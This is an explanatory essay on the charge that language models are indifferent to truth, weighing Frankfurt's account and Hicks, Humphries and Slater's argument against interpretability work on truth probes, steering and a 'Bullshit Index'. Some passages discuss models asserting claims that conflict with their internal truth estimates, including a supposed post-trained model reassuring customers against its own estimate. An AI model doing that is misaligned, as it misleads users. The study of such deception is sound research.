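# Internal truth representations and the claim that language models are indifferent to truth

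## The charge of indifference to truth and the reply from model internals

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by predicting, one piece at a time, how a passage is likely to continue. They underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which sometimes state falsehoods as fluently as facts. Most people call these falsehoods "hallucinations", but some philosophers argue that language models produce bullshit, in the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense of speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. The charge covers true outputs as well as false ones because it concerns how the models produce text.

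One reply to the charge draws on research into models' internals. Researchers report that true and false sentences produce different patterns in the numbers a model computes while processing them, and that altering these patterns can change the model's output. If they are right, "indifferent" seems to be the wrong word. The dispute is therefore about both what happens inside the models and what indifference is.

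The charge dates from soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *Output first*, a talk on the debate, Wyatt lists Marcus, Mollick, Bergstrom and Ogbunu, and Narayanan and Kapoor among the writers who made it, or simply asserted it, in 2022 and 2023. The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater gave it its best-known form in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), a journal article that drew more than 400,000 reads within weeks, according to Times Higher Education.

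### Frankfurt's liar and bullshitter

Suppose someone viewing an apartment asks the rental agent whether the street is quiet at night. If the agent knows there is a nightclub on the corner and answers "very quiet", the agent is lying. Now suppose a different agent, who has never been on the street after dark or asked anyone about it, gives the same answer because it helps rent the apartment. This second agent is bullshitting, even if the street turns out to be quiet.

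Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* (2005), first published as an essay in 1986, distinguishes liars from bullshitters by whether they need a view about what is true. A liar needs one in order to steer the listener away from the truth. The first agent must keep the nightclub in mind to hide it, while the second needs no view about the street. For most people, the falsity of a statement is a reason against making it, though perhaps a weak one. For the rare person who lies out of love of lying, it is a reason in favour, and for the bullshitter it has no weight either way. Frankfurt concludes that bullshit is a greater enemy of the truth than lying, because the liar still attends to the facts, while someone who bullshits habitually may lose the habit of doing so.

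Frankfurt adds a qualification that is important for language models. The bullshitter may pay attention to the facts when they affect his "getting away with what he says". If the nightclub's sign is visible from the window, the second agent will notice it and choose another selling point. So someone can pay attention to the facts and still be bullshitting, as long as he does so for an aim to which truth is incidental.

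Frankfurt describes bullshit in two ways in the book, and they do not quite match. In one passage, he takes its essence to be indifference to how things really are. His example is Fania Pascal, who told the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein after having her tonsils out that she felt like a dog that had been run over. By Pascal's account, Wittgenstein was disgusted because she did not know what such a dog feels like. Pascal was not lying, but she took no interest in whether the comparison was accurate. In a later passage, Frankfurt says the bullshitter is distinguished by misrepresenting what he is up to, posing as someone who is trying to report the facts. Wyatt combines the two descriptions by defining bullshitting as asserting something while being indifferent to its truth and intending to hide that indifference. Pascal seems to meet only the first condition.

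### The argument by cases

Hicks, Humphries and Slater turn this looseness in Frankfurt's account into a distinction between hard and soft bullshit. They define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. It is hard if the speaker intends it to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, and soft otherwise. Pascal's remark is soft bullshit, and so is much advertising, since few people suppose that the advertiser believes the slogans. The distinction lets them press the charge without first deciding whether a chatbot has a mind.

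Hicks and colleagues argue by cases that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit. If ChatGPT has no intentions, then trivially it does not intend to convey truths. If it has intentions, they must come from its design, and its designers built it to produce text that people cannot tell from human writing. On this view, it aims to be convincing rather than accurate. In both cases ChatGPT does not intend to convey truth, which Hicks and colleagues take to be enough for indifference.

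They concede that a program that looks for likely continuations will often be right, because people write true things more often than chance would predict, and so a true continuation will often be a likely one. They still hold to the charge, because a human bullshitter can also beat chance, and good bullshit usually has some truth in it, which is part of why it convinces. Where ChatGPT does track the truth, they write, it does so "indirectly, and incidentally".

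Hicks and colleagues consider the objection that a rock also has no intention to convey truths, yet we don't call it a bullshitter. They reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like a series of assertions, and that its design makes the text persuasive. This reply assumes that a mere absence of concern for truth counts as indifference, which some of their critics dispute.

Hicks and colleagues are more tentative about hard bullshit, which requires an intention to deceive. ChatGPT's function is to imitate human speech, and it acquired that function through training that resembles selection, which some philosophers of mind think can give a thing goals of its own. ChatGPT might also count as having intentions under Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. On either view, the closest thing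 ChatGPT has to an intention is to pass for an ordinary partner in conversation. That would be deception about its agenda, and so hard bullshit. They accept that this conclusion depends on contested views about minds. Even if it is wrong, they argue, someone in the chain from designer to user is trying to deceive the reader about the nature of the exercise.

Hicks and colleagues also ask whether ChatGPT has beliefs, which they explain as internal representational states that aim to track the truth, and, if so, whether its utterances match them. The reply from model internals depends on these questions. If the utterances match the beliefs, ChatGPT's false statements would be something like hallucinations; otherwise they are likely to be lies or bullshit. Hicks and colleagues think there are strong reasons to doubt that ChatGPT has beliefs it is trying to share, and for those reasons they cite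 *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), by the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann. The article only partly supports them. Levinstein and Herrmann criticize the methods then available for identifying a model's beliefs, but they also reject the arguments that language models cannot have beliefs, and they treat the question as largely empirical.

In *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, a Scientific American article for a general audience, Hicks, Humphries and Slater go further and say they see little reason to think that the outputs connect to "any kind of internal representation at all". This claim is about what the program contains, so researchers can test it. The argument by cases is much harder to test, because its first branch holds regardless of what the program contains.

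*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) agrees with them that truth is not a relevant criterion for a model's responses, but does not accept their conclusion. It denies that a model can carelessly talk nonsense, arguing that carelessness would require an internal state and a motivation. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, calls their argument incoherent in its broader aims and finds earlier replies by Fisher, by Tigard, and by Gunkel and Coghlan incomplete.

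### What happens inside a language model

The reply from model internals requires some technical vocabulary. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain most of it plainly in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, using the example prompt "New Orleans is in".

The program splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and converts each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a long series of computations called layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the list for "Orleans" comes to reflect the "New" before it. Then a small neural network transforms each list separately. A token's list at a given layer is called an activation, and in current models it is thousands of numbers long. From the last layer's activation for the last token, the model computes a probability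 for every token that might come next. "Louisiana" should get a high probability here and "banana" a very low one. The program picks a likely token, adds it to the prompt and runs again.

The prediction depends only on that final activation, so anything that influences the next token must affect it. If the truth of a statement affects the model's output, it must do so through the activations, where researchers can look for the effect.

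Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token in a passage, and the developers adjust its parameters slightly so that it will give the actual next token a higher probability. They repeat this over an enormous quantity of text. The second stage, post-training, often uses rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, the model generates several answers to one prompt, people rate them, and the training shifts the model toward the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Usually a second model learns to predict the ratings and does part of the rating. Other forms of post-training reward answers that pass an automatic check, such as a correct solution to an arithmetic problem.

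Hicks and colleagues base their case on next-word prediction and say little about post-training. *The Polite Liar* (2025) extends the charge to post-training, arguing that a system whose reward function is indifferent to truth is already bullshitting, whatever its intentions. But post-training can also count against the charge. According to Wyatt, Gunkel and Coghlan object that models tuned for correctness appear to track the truth, and that it is therefore misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it.

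An activation of a thousand numbers marks a point in a space of a thousand dimensions, just as two numbers mark a point on a map. Herrmann and Levinstein ask the reader to imagine a model whose activations have only two numbers. Suppose the activations for many true statements gather on one side of a plot and those for many false statements gather on the other. An arrow from the false side to the true side is then a truth direction, meaning a direction in the space of activations along which true and false statements separate.

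To find out how far along such a direction an activation lies, one multiplies each of its numbers by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here the h's are the numbers in the activation, the w's are weights that define the direction, and b is a constant that sets the dividing line. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes this score and labels the statement true if the score is above zero and false if it is below. Researchers fit the weights using statements they already know to be true or false. The probe is separate from the language model, and its only input is the activation, not the statement. Herrmann and Levinstein compare it to judging from a brain scan alone whether a person believes the claim they are thinking about. Probes have also worked well on other subjects, such as identifying whether a word is plural and where the pieces are in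 a game of Othello.

Steering goes in the opposite direction. The researcher takes an activation in the middle of the computation, adds some multiple of the truth direction to it, and lets the remaining layers run as usual:

new activation = old activation + α × (truth direction)

The number α sets the size and sign of the push. If the output changes as expected, say from "false" to "true" when the model classifies a statement, the direction has some influence on the output. Such experiments are hardly possible on people, but researchers can access every number inside an open model and restart it from the same state as often as they like.

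### The reply in four steps

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that sceptics about belief in language models wrongly infer how a system achieves its training goal from the goal itself. Natural selection favours reproduction rather than truth, yet it produced human beings, who track the truth in at least some domains. Similarly, a program trained only to predict text might come to track truth because doing so helps it predict text. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) addresses the wider question of whether models rely on superficial statistics or form internal structures rich enough to compare with human understanding.

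That a model might track truth does not show that any model does, and still less that the word "indifferent" is wrong. To get that far, the reply has to establish four claims:

1. The model's activations carry information about whether statements are true.
2. This information concerns truth itself, and not merely some property that usually goes with truth.
3. The model uses the information in producing text.
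4. A system that uses information about truth in this way is not indifferent to truth.

Each claim builds on the ones before it. Herrmann and Levinstein define an "internal representation of truth" as a mechanism by which a model tags a sentence as true or false, or with some degree of confidence, and uses the tag to compute its output. This definition combines the first three claims. A model that satisfies them is truth-sensitive, meaning that its internal states vary with the truth of statements and its outputs depend on those states. The fourth claim links truth-sensitivity to the rejection of the charge.

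Probes supply the main evidence for the first claim. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), for example, studies the activations that models compute for simple statements that are plainly true or plainly false. If a probe can separate true statements from false ones that it wasn't fitted on, the activations contain something that distinguishes the two. Theoretical arguments also bear on this claim, by giving reasons to expect or doubt that training on text would put such information there.

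The second claim needs other evidence, because a probe can succeed for the wrong reason. "Paris is the capital of France" is true, but it is also widely believed and a very likely string of words. A probe that detected only one of these other properties would still classify the sentence correctly. Researchers try to rule out such truth-correlated features with transfer tests, in which they fit a probe on one kind of statement and try it on another. For example, they might fit it on plain sentences and test it on negated ones, or fit it on geography and test it on arithmetic. They can also choose statements whose truth doesn't match these features, such as popular misconceptions. Marks and Tegmark describe the whole line of work as controversial, in part because other researchers have found probes that fail to generalise in basic ways.

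Even a probe that really did detect truth would leave the third claim open. A blood sample carries information about a person's age, and a laboratory can extract it, but the person does not consult their blood when somebody asks how old they are. Information in the activations could be idle in the same way. Steering bears on this directly, since it changes the supposed truth signal and leaves the prompt as it was. A second kind of evidence comes from comparing a model's internal estimate of whether something is true with what the model goes on to assert. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, propose a measure for this purpose, which they call the Bullshit Index:

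BI = 1 − |r|

The correlation r is measured across many statements, between the probability the model assigns to a statement being true and whether the model explicitly claims it is true. It is near 1 for an honest speaker, whose claims match their beliefs, and near −1 for a consistent liar, whose claims contradict them, so the index is close to 0 for both. The index approaches 1 only when claims and internal estimates are nearly uncorrelated. This roughly matches Frankfurt's contrast between the liar and the bullshitter. Liang and colleagues take the internal estimate from the probability the model gives to the first token of its answer to a multiple-choice question, not from a probe, so their results and the probing results concern different signals.

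Steering can show that a signal affects the output when an experimenter changes it, while comparison shows whether the output follows the signal without intervention. A model might respond to steering in the laboratory and still, after post-training on user satisfaction, keep giving customers assurances that conflict with its own internal estimate of what is true.

Experiments alone could not establish the fourth claim, because it depends on what counts as indifference to truth. The rental agent who glances out of the window and sees the nightclub's sign is using information about what is true, but Frankfurt would still call the sales talk bullshit. A defender of the charge can therefore accept the first three claims and reject the fourth. Hicks and colleagues leave room for this position by allowing that ChatGPT may track truth incidentally. Evidence about activations threatens their first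 case even less, since a program without intentions does not intend to convey truth, whatever its activations contain. Assessing the fourth claim requires philosophical argument about when an internal state that tracks truth counts as a belief, and about whether a speaker who relies on such states only to be convincing or to earn a reward cares about the truth in Frankfurt's sense.

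## Theory: why a system trained to predict text might represent truth

Pre-training only pushes a language model to give a high probability to the next token, whether the passage comes from an encyclopedia or a forum for conspiracy theorists. The model gets no labels showing which sentences are true, so it is not obvious why its activations should carry information about truth, and some critics have argued that they could not.

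### The denial

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) argues that a user who enters the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are most likely to come next in human writing. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to that question. "Little star" is an equally good answer for "Twinkle twinkle", as is "the Shire" for a prompt about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed. Readers know that only the Moon landing happened, but the model performs the same operation on all three prompts and does not treat statements of fact differently. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" therefore differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

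Shanahan considers the objection that training might produce internal mechanisms that deserve to be called knowledge or belief. He replies that no mechanism of this kind could, on its own, respond to whether the predicted words are true. In his view, the model has no access to an outside reality to check its words against and no other speakers to agree or disagree with, and he says it may contain knowledge only in the sense that an encyclopedia does.

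In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues had already reached a similar conclusion by arguing from the training data. On their account, a language pairs forms with meanings, and a model receives only the forms. It writes without communicative intent and without a model of the world or the reader. They call such a system a "stochastic parrot", which stitches words together according to how they combined in the training data. They argue that the result seems coherent because people interpret fluent text as if somebody meant something by it.

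Shanahan (2024) later qualified the argument in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, saying that readers had wrongly taken the earlier paper to claim that a chatbot is "just" a next-token predictor and so cannot have beliefs. The earlier paper was about when the word "belief" is appropriate. For Shanahan, the word suits creatures that find things out and then act differently. A person asked whether a pot is full of water can go and look, while a simple chatbot cannot. The word becomes more appropriate as developers add images, web search and eventually a robot body.

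This clarification concerns only what to call a model's internal states. Some of those states may still vary with truth, since training a model to predict text does not rule that out.

### Truth as a means to prediction

Levinstein and Herrmann make this point against both papers in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Their example is an investor who cares only about her returns but still needs beliefs about which firms will do well in order to make money. Similarly, an agent in standard decision theory chooses the act with the highest expected utility, calculated from a probability function (its beliefs) and a utility function (its desires). The agent needs the probabilities to choose well, even though it values only the utility. Tracking truth could likewise help a language model predict text.

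Levinstein and Herrmann concede, however, that some settings give no pressure towards true beliefs. In some strategic interactions, an agent does better by misperceiving the payoffs. In other settings, learning from the environment has no net benefit, so there is no pressure to form beliefs of any kind. They therefore leave the question of whether language models have beliefs to experiment.

They also leave part of the objection unanswered. Even if a model tracks something like truth, a sceptic can say that the state that tracks it does not represent the world and so cannot be true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest studying a model's latent variables, which are quantities it cannot observe but uses to predict what it can observe. For example, someone predicting a series of coin tosses might estimate the coin's bias. The truth of a passage could play a similar role in predicting text.

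### How a small transformer learns to separate true from false

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, built a model that learns to represent truth by predicting text. They start from what they call the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also say that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore better predict the second.

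To test the idea, they trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with a single layer. Each training example has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute, as in "France Paris Japan Tokyo". In most examples, both attributes are correct. In the rest, both are drawn at random. All examples have the same format, so the model cannot use style or vocabulary to spot the false ones.

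Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how a simplified version of the model detects falsehood. When the model reaches the second subject, its attention mechanism has mixed in information from the first two tokens. The subject "France" contributes the attribute that the model has memorised for it, Paris, and the attribute in the text enters with the opposite sign. If the text also has "Paris", the two contributions largely cancel. If it has "Lima", they do not, and the resulting activation vector is longer. The next step, normalisation, rescales every activation to the same length. This magnifies what remains after a true statement, so the model predicts the second attribute confidently. After a false statement, the contributions that did not cancel make the prediction less confident. The researchers prove that a straight boundary can separate true from false examples after normalisation but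 not before it.

This mechanism needs memorised facts to compare with the text, and the model learned the facts first. In the main experiment, with 512 subjects and 99% true examples, it had memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches of training. At that stage it still predicted a correct second attribute after a false first one. A linear truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model stopped giving the correct attribute a high probability in false examples. The signal took longer to appear when more than 99% of examples were true, and it never appeared when all of them were.

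### Why the signal lowers prediction error

Developers measure prediction error, or loss, as the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is one bit if that probability was one half and about 6.6 bits if it was 1%.

Suppose every document makes two statements about capital cities. Half of the documents are reliable and name the right capital both times. The other half are unreliable and name a random city from a list of 100. Two models have memorised all the capitals, but only one uses the first statement to judge the second.

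The model that ignores the first statement always gives the correct second capital a probability of 50.5%, which is 50% for the reliable documents plus half a percentage point for the unreliable ones that are right by chance. If the first statement gives Lima as the capital of France, the other model infers that the document is unreliable and gives each city on the list 1%. If the statement gives Paris, the document is almost certainly reliable, and the model gives the correct second capital 99%.

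| | Ignores the first statement | Uses the first statement |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct second capital after a true first statement | 50.5% | 99% |
| Probability of the correct second capital after a false first statement | 50.5% | 1% |
| Average loss in reliable documents | 0.99 bits | 0.01 bits |
| Average loss in unreliable documents | 7.58 bits | 6.71 bits |
| Average loss overall | 4.28 bits | 3.36 bits |

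Using the first statement saves 0.92 bits per document, and training favours whatever lowers the loss. Ravfogel and colleagues give a general formula for the saving when the model knows which kind of document it is reading and the list of possible attributes is very long:

saving = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

Here ρ is the share of true documents. The saving peaks at one bit when half of the documents are true. In the main experiment, where 99% were true, the saving was only about 0.08 bits, but that was still enough for the signal to emerge.

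### From the small model to real text

The argument applies to real models only if falsehoods cluster in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for this in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events by whether they were certain to have happened. About 2% of the events were "certain-false". Two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak evidence that falsehoods cluster, because the labels record how an article presents an event. An accurate report that a meeting did not take place would contain a "certain-false" event.

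Tests on language models are more direct. Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on pairs of ordinary English sentences that were either both true or both false, and again the models memorised the facts before they developed a truth signal. They also tested Llama 3 8B, which Meta had trained on ordinary text. It gave the correct last word of a sentence about 4.5 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. Adding a truth direction to its activations tended to bring the probability of the correct word back up. However, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues later found in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) that steering along a more general truth direction slightly worsened a model's answers.

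Ravfogel and colleagues call their small model a proof of concept and do not expect large models to use exactly the same mechanism. They also use a narrow definition of truth, in which the "true" attribute is the one that appears most often with its subject in the training data. If most documents had named Lima as the capital of France, the same mechanism would have marked "Paris" as false.

### From generating text to classifying it

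In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove that if a model's probabilities poorly distinguish valid text from errors, the model will also generate many errors.

The proof divides all plausible strings of text into a set V of valid strings and a set E of errors, and it assumes that the training text contains only valid ones. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that it gives to strings in E. Now take a test in which half of the items are valid strings from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random. To use the language model as a classifier, one labels a string valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If err_iiv is the share of test items that this classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid"), then:

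err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to strings above the threshold and the total the training distribution gives them. Pre-training tends to keep δ small, because if it were large, simply scaling the model's probabilities for those strings up or down could lower the loss.

The inequality holds because the classifier can fail in only two ways, and both imply errors in the model's output. If the classifier accepts an error as valid, the model must give that error a probability above 1/|E|, so a model whose classifier accepts a tenth of all possible errors will generate errors at least a tenth of the time. If the classifier rejects many valid strings, much of the training distribution lies below the threshold, and if the model is calibrated, much of its output does too. The valid strings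 below the threshold have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest of that low-probability output must be errors.

Birthdays are a good example, since each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. If a birthday never appears in the training text, a model has no reliable way to tell the right date from the wrong ones, and a calibrated model will make errors. Kalai and colleagues also show that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in training, we should expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong right after pre-training.

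Kalai and colleagues remark that generating text "implicitly requires" an answer to whether each candidate is valid, but their theorem does not imply that a good language model must contain a truth detector. The classifier in the proof is a threshold that an outside observer applies to the model's output probabilities. The observer could build such a classifier from any probability distribution over strings, even one written down in a table. Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis does not depend on next-word prediction or on the transformer design, and they apply part of it to trigram models, which choose each word based only on the previous two.

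Validity is also not the same as truth. "Greatings. How kan eye help?" counts as an error, and "I don't know" can count as valid. More importantly, the theorem assumes that all of the training text is valid, so a model that had learned only what the training text is like would separate valid strings from errors just as well as one that had learned what is true.

### The persona hypothesis

Real training text contains many falsehoods. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed an earlier theory of how a model could separate true from false when its training text includes both the US Centers for Disease Control and the conspiracy site InfoWars. On this theory, the model represents what kind of author is speaking. Truthful authors share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, and the model groups them into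 a truthful "persona". Given a prompt, it infers which persona fits and continues the text accordingly.

The researchers tested this on Alpaca, an early chatbot model, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A linear probe given only the activations for the question could predict, somewhat better than chance, whether the answer would be truthful. This suggests that the model's activations already contained some information about the likely speaker before it began to answer. The researchers then trained Alpaca further on truthful answers to some of the questions. On other questions, about unrelated facts, its share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers instead reduced the share to 10%. The training could not have taught Alpaca the facts needed for the test questions, so it must have changed something more general.

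Joshi and colleagues also trained a small transformer on invented arithmetic. Each operator had two meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers randomly labelled one of them "true". Some simulated authors nearly always used the true meanings and others nearly always used the false ones. A probe could then predict whether the model was about to give a true answer, even for operators it had not been fitted on. It did worse when no group of authors was truthful across all operators. Further probes recovered both the true and the false answer from the model's activations, whichever author it was imitating. Joshi and colleagues infer that the model computes both answers and then picks the one that matches the author it is imitating.

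The researchers chose the "true" meanings at random, so nothing in the arithmetic marked one group of authors as truthful. The model learned that there were two groups, and the researchers labeled one of them truthful. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge a similar worry about real models, whose truthful persona may rest on superficial features that only accompany truth. Later work by Ravfogel and colleagues removes part of this worry, since their small model developed a truth signal without any difference in style to rely on. But that signal also helps the model identify what kind of document it has been given.

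### Where prediction gives no pressure towards truth

In the experiments by Ravfogel and colleagues, false attributes were random. Real misconceptions are often consistent with one another, and a model might treat consistent falsehoods differently from random ones. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) studied this by training transformers on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would assign the correct solution a probability of 50%.

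A model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the time when the wrong solutions contained random errors, but only 49% of the time, which is no preference, when they followed one consistent false rule. The contrast persisted in models of up to about three billion parameters, which are far smaller than commercial ones. When the false rule appeared more often than the truth, the models favoured the false rule. However, the models did prefer correct solutions to those that followed one false rule of a different design, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this exception. He concludes that in these settings the training objective contains no inherent "truth compass".

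Krestnikov measured output probabilities, so a model that assigned equal probability to true and false solutions could still have represented the difference between them. Representing that difference could help the model predict text if the false solutions came in separate documents. But prediction alone would only require the model to track which set of answers the current document follows, without representing one set as true and the other as false.

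*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) suggests that real models sometimes learn a substitute for truth. It tested whether models follow what is true or what sounds true. It showed them obvious examples, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan, then tested them on common misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. During pre-training, models switched back and forth between following what is true and what sounds true, rather than steadily improving.

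*Represented but misread* (2026) examined two models that had only been pre-trained. A probe fitted on simple statements about cities and countries gave the wrong answers on negated ones. It had apparently tracked whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the word "not". This is roughly what one would expect from a signal that compares the text with memorised pairs. However, probes fitted on the negated statements themselves could separate the true ones from the false ones perfectly.

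Post-training can also fail to reward honesty about uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used tests of language models give no credit for "I don't know". A model that always guesses will score higher on them than one that gives that answer when it is unsure, even if both have the same information about what is true.

### Why the theory serves both sides

People who reject the charge of bullshit can use this theory to rebut one argument for it. Representing whether statements are true can help a system that only predicts text, and in at least one small transformer researchers can trace how the model forms this representation and how its predictions depend on it.

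Critics can also accept this theory's explanation of the signal. If the signal exists because it lowers prediction error, it seems to track truth only incidentally, which Hicks, Humphries and Slater already allow. This leaves open whether using truth only as a means counts as caring about it. Accurate prediction also does not always favour saying what is true. In the invented example, the model that tracks truth gives the correct capital a probability of 99% after a true statement and 1% after a false one. It predicts unreliable documents better because it has learned when a true statement is unlikely to come next.

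## Probes that separate true from false statements

If training on text encourages a model to represent truth, the activations of ordinary language models should differ between true and false statements. Researchers began looking for this difference in 2022 and 2023, before Ravfogel and colleagues explained how it might arise. They mainly used probes, which are small classifiers that score an activation by a weighted sum of its numbers.

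### How researchers build a probe

The researcher first needs statements whose truth or falsehood is undisputed, and usually generates them from a table of facts. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) uses sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and false ones that name the wrong country. The researcher then runs the model on the sentences and records one activation for each.

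Training a probe means choosing a token and a layer to read activations from. Most researchers take the last token, often the full stop, because attention only carries information forward and so only the last position can reflect the whole sentence. The layer is harder to choose. Early layers largely represent wording and the final ones prepare the next token, so many researchers use a layer near the middle. Poulis and colleagues instead fitted a separate probe at every layer of a 32-layer Llama model. The probes were almost perfect from the fourth layer for simple statements about cities, but became accurate only at much later layers for sums such as "37 + 15 = 52", presumably because the model must work out the sum before its activations can reflect whether the stated answer is right.

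Each activation in this model has 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe has 4,096 weights. That is enough to separate almost any 4,000 statements into any two groups, even if the labels are random. Accuracy on the statements used for fitting therefore means very little. Researchers test the probe on statements they held out.

There are two common ways to find the weights. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability that the statement is true:

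p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here w·h is a weighted sum of the entries of the activation h, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to minimize the average loss, which is −log p for a true statement and −log(1 − p) for a false one. Developers use the same loss in pre-training, but apply it to tokens instead of labels.

The other way, which Marks and Tegmark used, requires no search. The researcher averages the activations of the true statements, averages those of the false ones, and subtracts:

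w = μ_true − μ_false

b = −w·(μ_true + μ_false) / 2

The vector w is the difference-of-means direction, and this choice of b puts the dividing line halfway between the two averages. Logistic regression usually does better at separating the statements it was fitted on, but it can do so by relying on chance patterns in them. The difference of means depends only on the two averages. Some versions also correct for directions in which activations vary widely within each group.

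### A worked example

Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers, and four statements produce these values:

| Statement | Label | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima is in Peru | true | (5, 0) | 6 |
| Rome is in Italy | true | (9, 4) | 14 |
| Rome is in Peru | false | (6, 7) | −4 |
| Lima is in Italy | false | (0, 1) | −16 |

Neither number alone separates the true statements from the false ones. The first number is 5 and 9 for the true statements and 6 and 0 for the false ones, so the two ranges overlap, as they do for the second number.

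The true statements average (7, 2) and the false ones (3, 4), so the difference-of-means direction is (4, −2). The point halfway between the averages is (5, 3), whose weighted sum is 4 × 5 − 2 × 3 = 14, so b is −14 and the score is 4h₁ − 2h₂ − 14. For "Lima is in Peru" the score is 20 − 0 − 14 = 6, which is above zero, so the probe labels the statement true. It also labels the other three correctly.

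Researchers then test the probe on statements they didn't use to fit it. Suppose "Cairo is in Egypt" produces the activation (8, 5) and "Cairo is in Norway" produces (3, 2). The first scores 32 − 10 − 14 = 8 and the second scores −6, so the probe correctly labels the first true and the second false. The probe contains no information about Cairo, so the information that distinguishes the two statements must come from the model.

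### Azaria and Mitchell's classifier

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, made this kind of test stricter by training a classifier on five topics and testing it on a sixth. They did this for each of six topics (cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts), using 6,084 true and false sentences in total. Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers rather than a linear probe, so their results do not show that truth lies along a single direction.

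Azaria and Mitchell took activations from two models with about seven billion parameters each. Probes on the best layer of Meta's OPT-6.7b averaged 71% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Probes on the best layer of the newer LLaMA2-7b averaged 83%, ranging from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. Azaria and Mitchell conjecture that the models' training text covered cities better than elements.

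Two controls make it unlikely that the classifier simply learned from the wording. The same network trained on activations from BERT, an older language model, reached only 54% accuracy. With randomly shuffled labels, the classifier could fit only 62.5% of its training sentences, compared with 86.4% with the real labels.

Azaria and Mitchell also compared the classifier's scores with the probability OPT-6.7b gave to each sentence, which depends heavily on the sentence's length and how common its words are. The model gave "The Earth is flat" nearly 18,000 times the probability of "The world is round and rotates", while the classifier scored the first at 0.03 and the second at 0.62. This suggests that the classifier detects something other than how likely a sentence is as text, though the comparison covers only a few chosen sentences. The classifier wrongly gave one of them, "Kevin Durant is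 a basketeer", a score of 0.05, although the researchers count it as true and the same claim with "basketball player" scored 0.99.

In the main experiment, the model only read sentences that other people had supplied, so it was not lying, despite the paper's title. A smaller test used 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written. Accuracy was at most 64%, rising to 71% after the researchers used some of the sentences to choose a better cut-off.

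When asked directly whether the supplied sentences were true, OPT-6.7b was right only about 54% of the time, even with a few worked examples in the prompt. The model was poor at answering questions of any kind and may have failed to do the task, so the low score doesn't show that it contains information about truth that it withholds. GPT-4, a much stronger model, correctly judged 84% of the 245 sentences when Azaria and Mitchell asked it directly.

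### Finding a direction without labels

A probe fitted on human labels can at best reproduce human judgements, including the mistaken ones. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true or both be false.

Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, starts with yes-no questions. It pairs each question with the answer "Yes" and then with the answer "No", and records the model's activation for both versions. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word. To remove it, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" versions and the average "No" activation from all the "No" versions. A linear probe then assigns each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". The researchers choose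 its weights to minimise the sum of two losses:

consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

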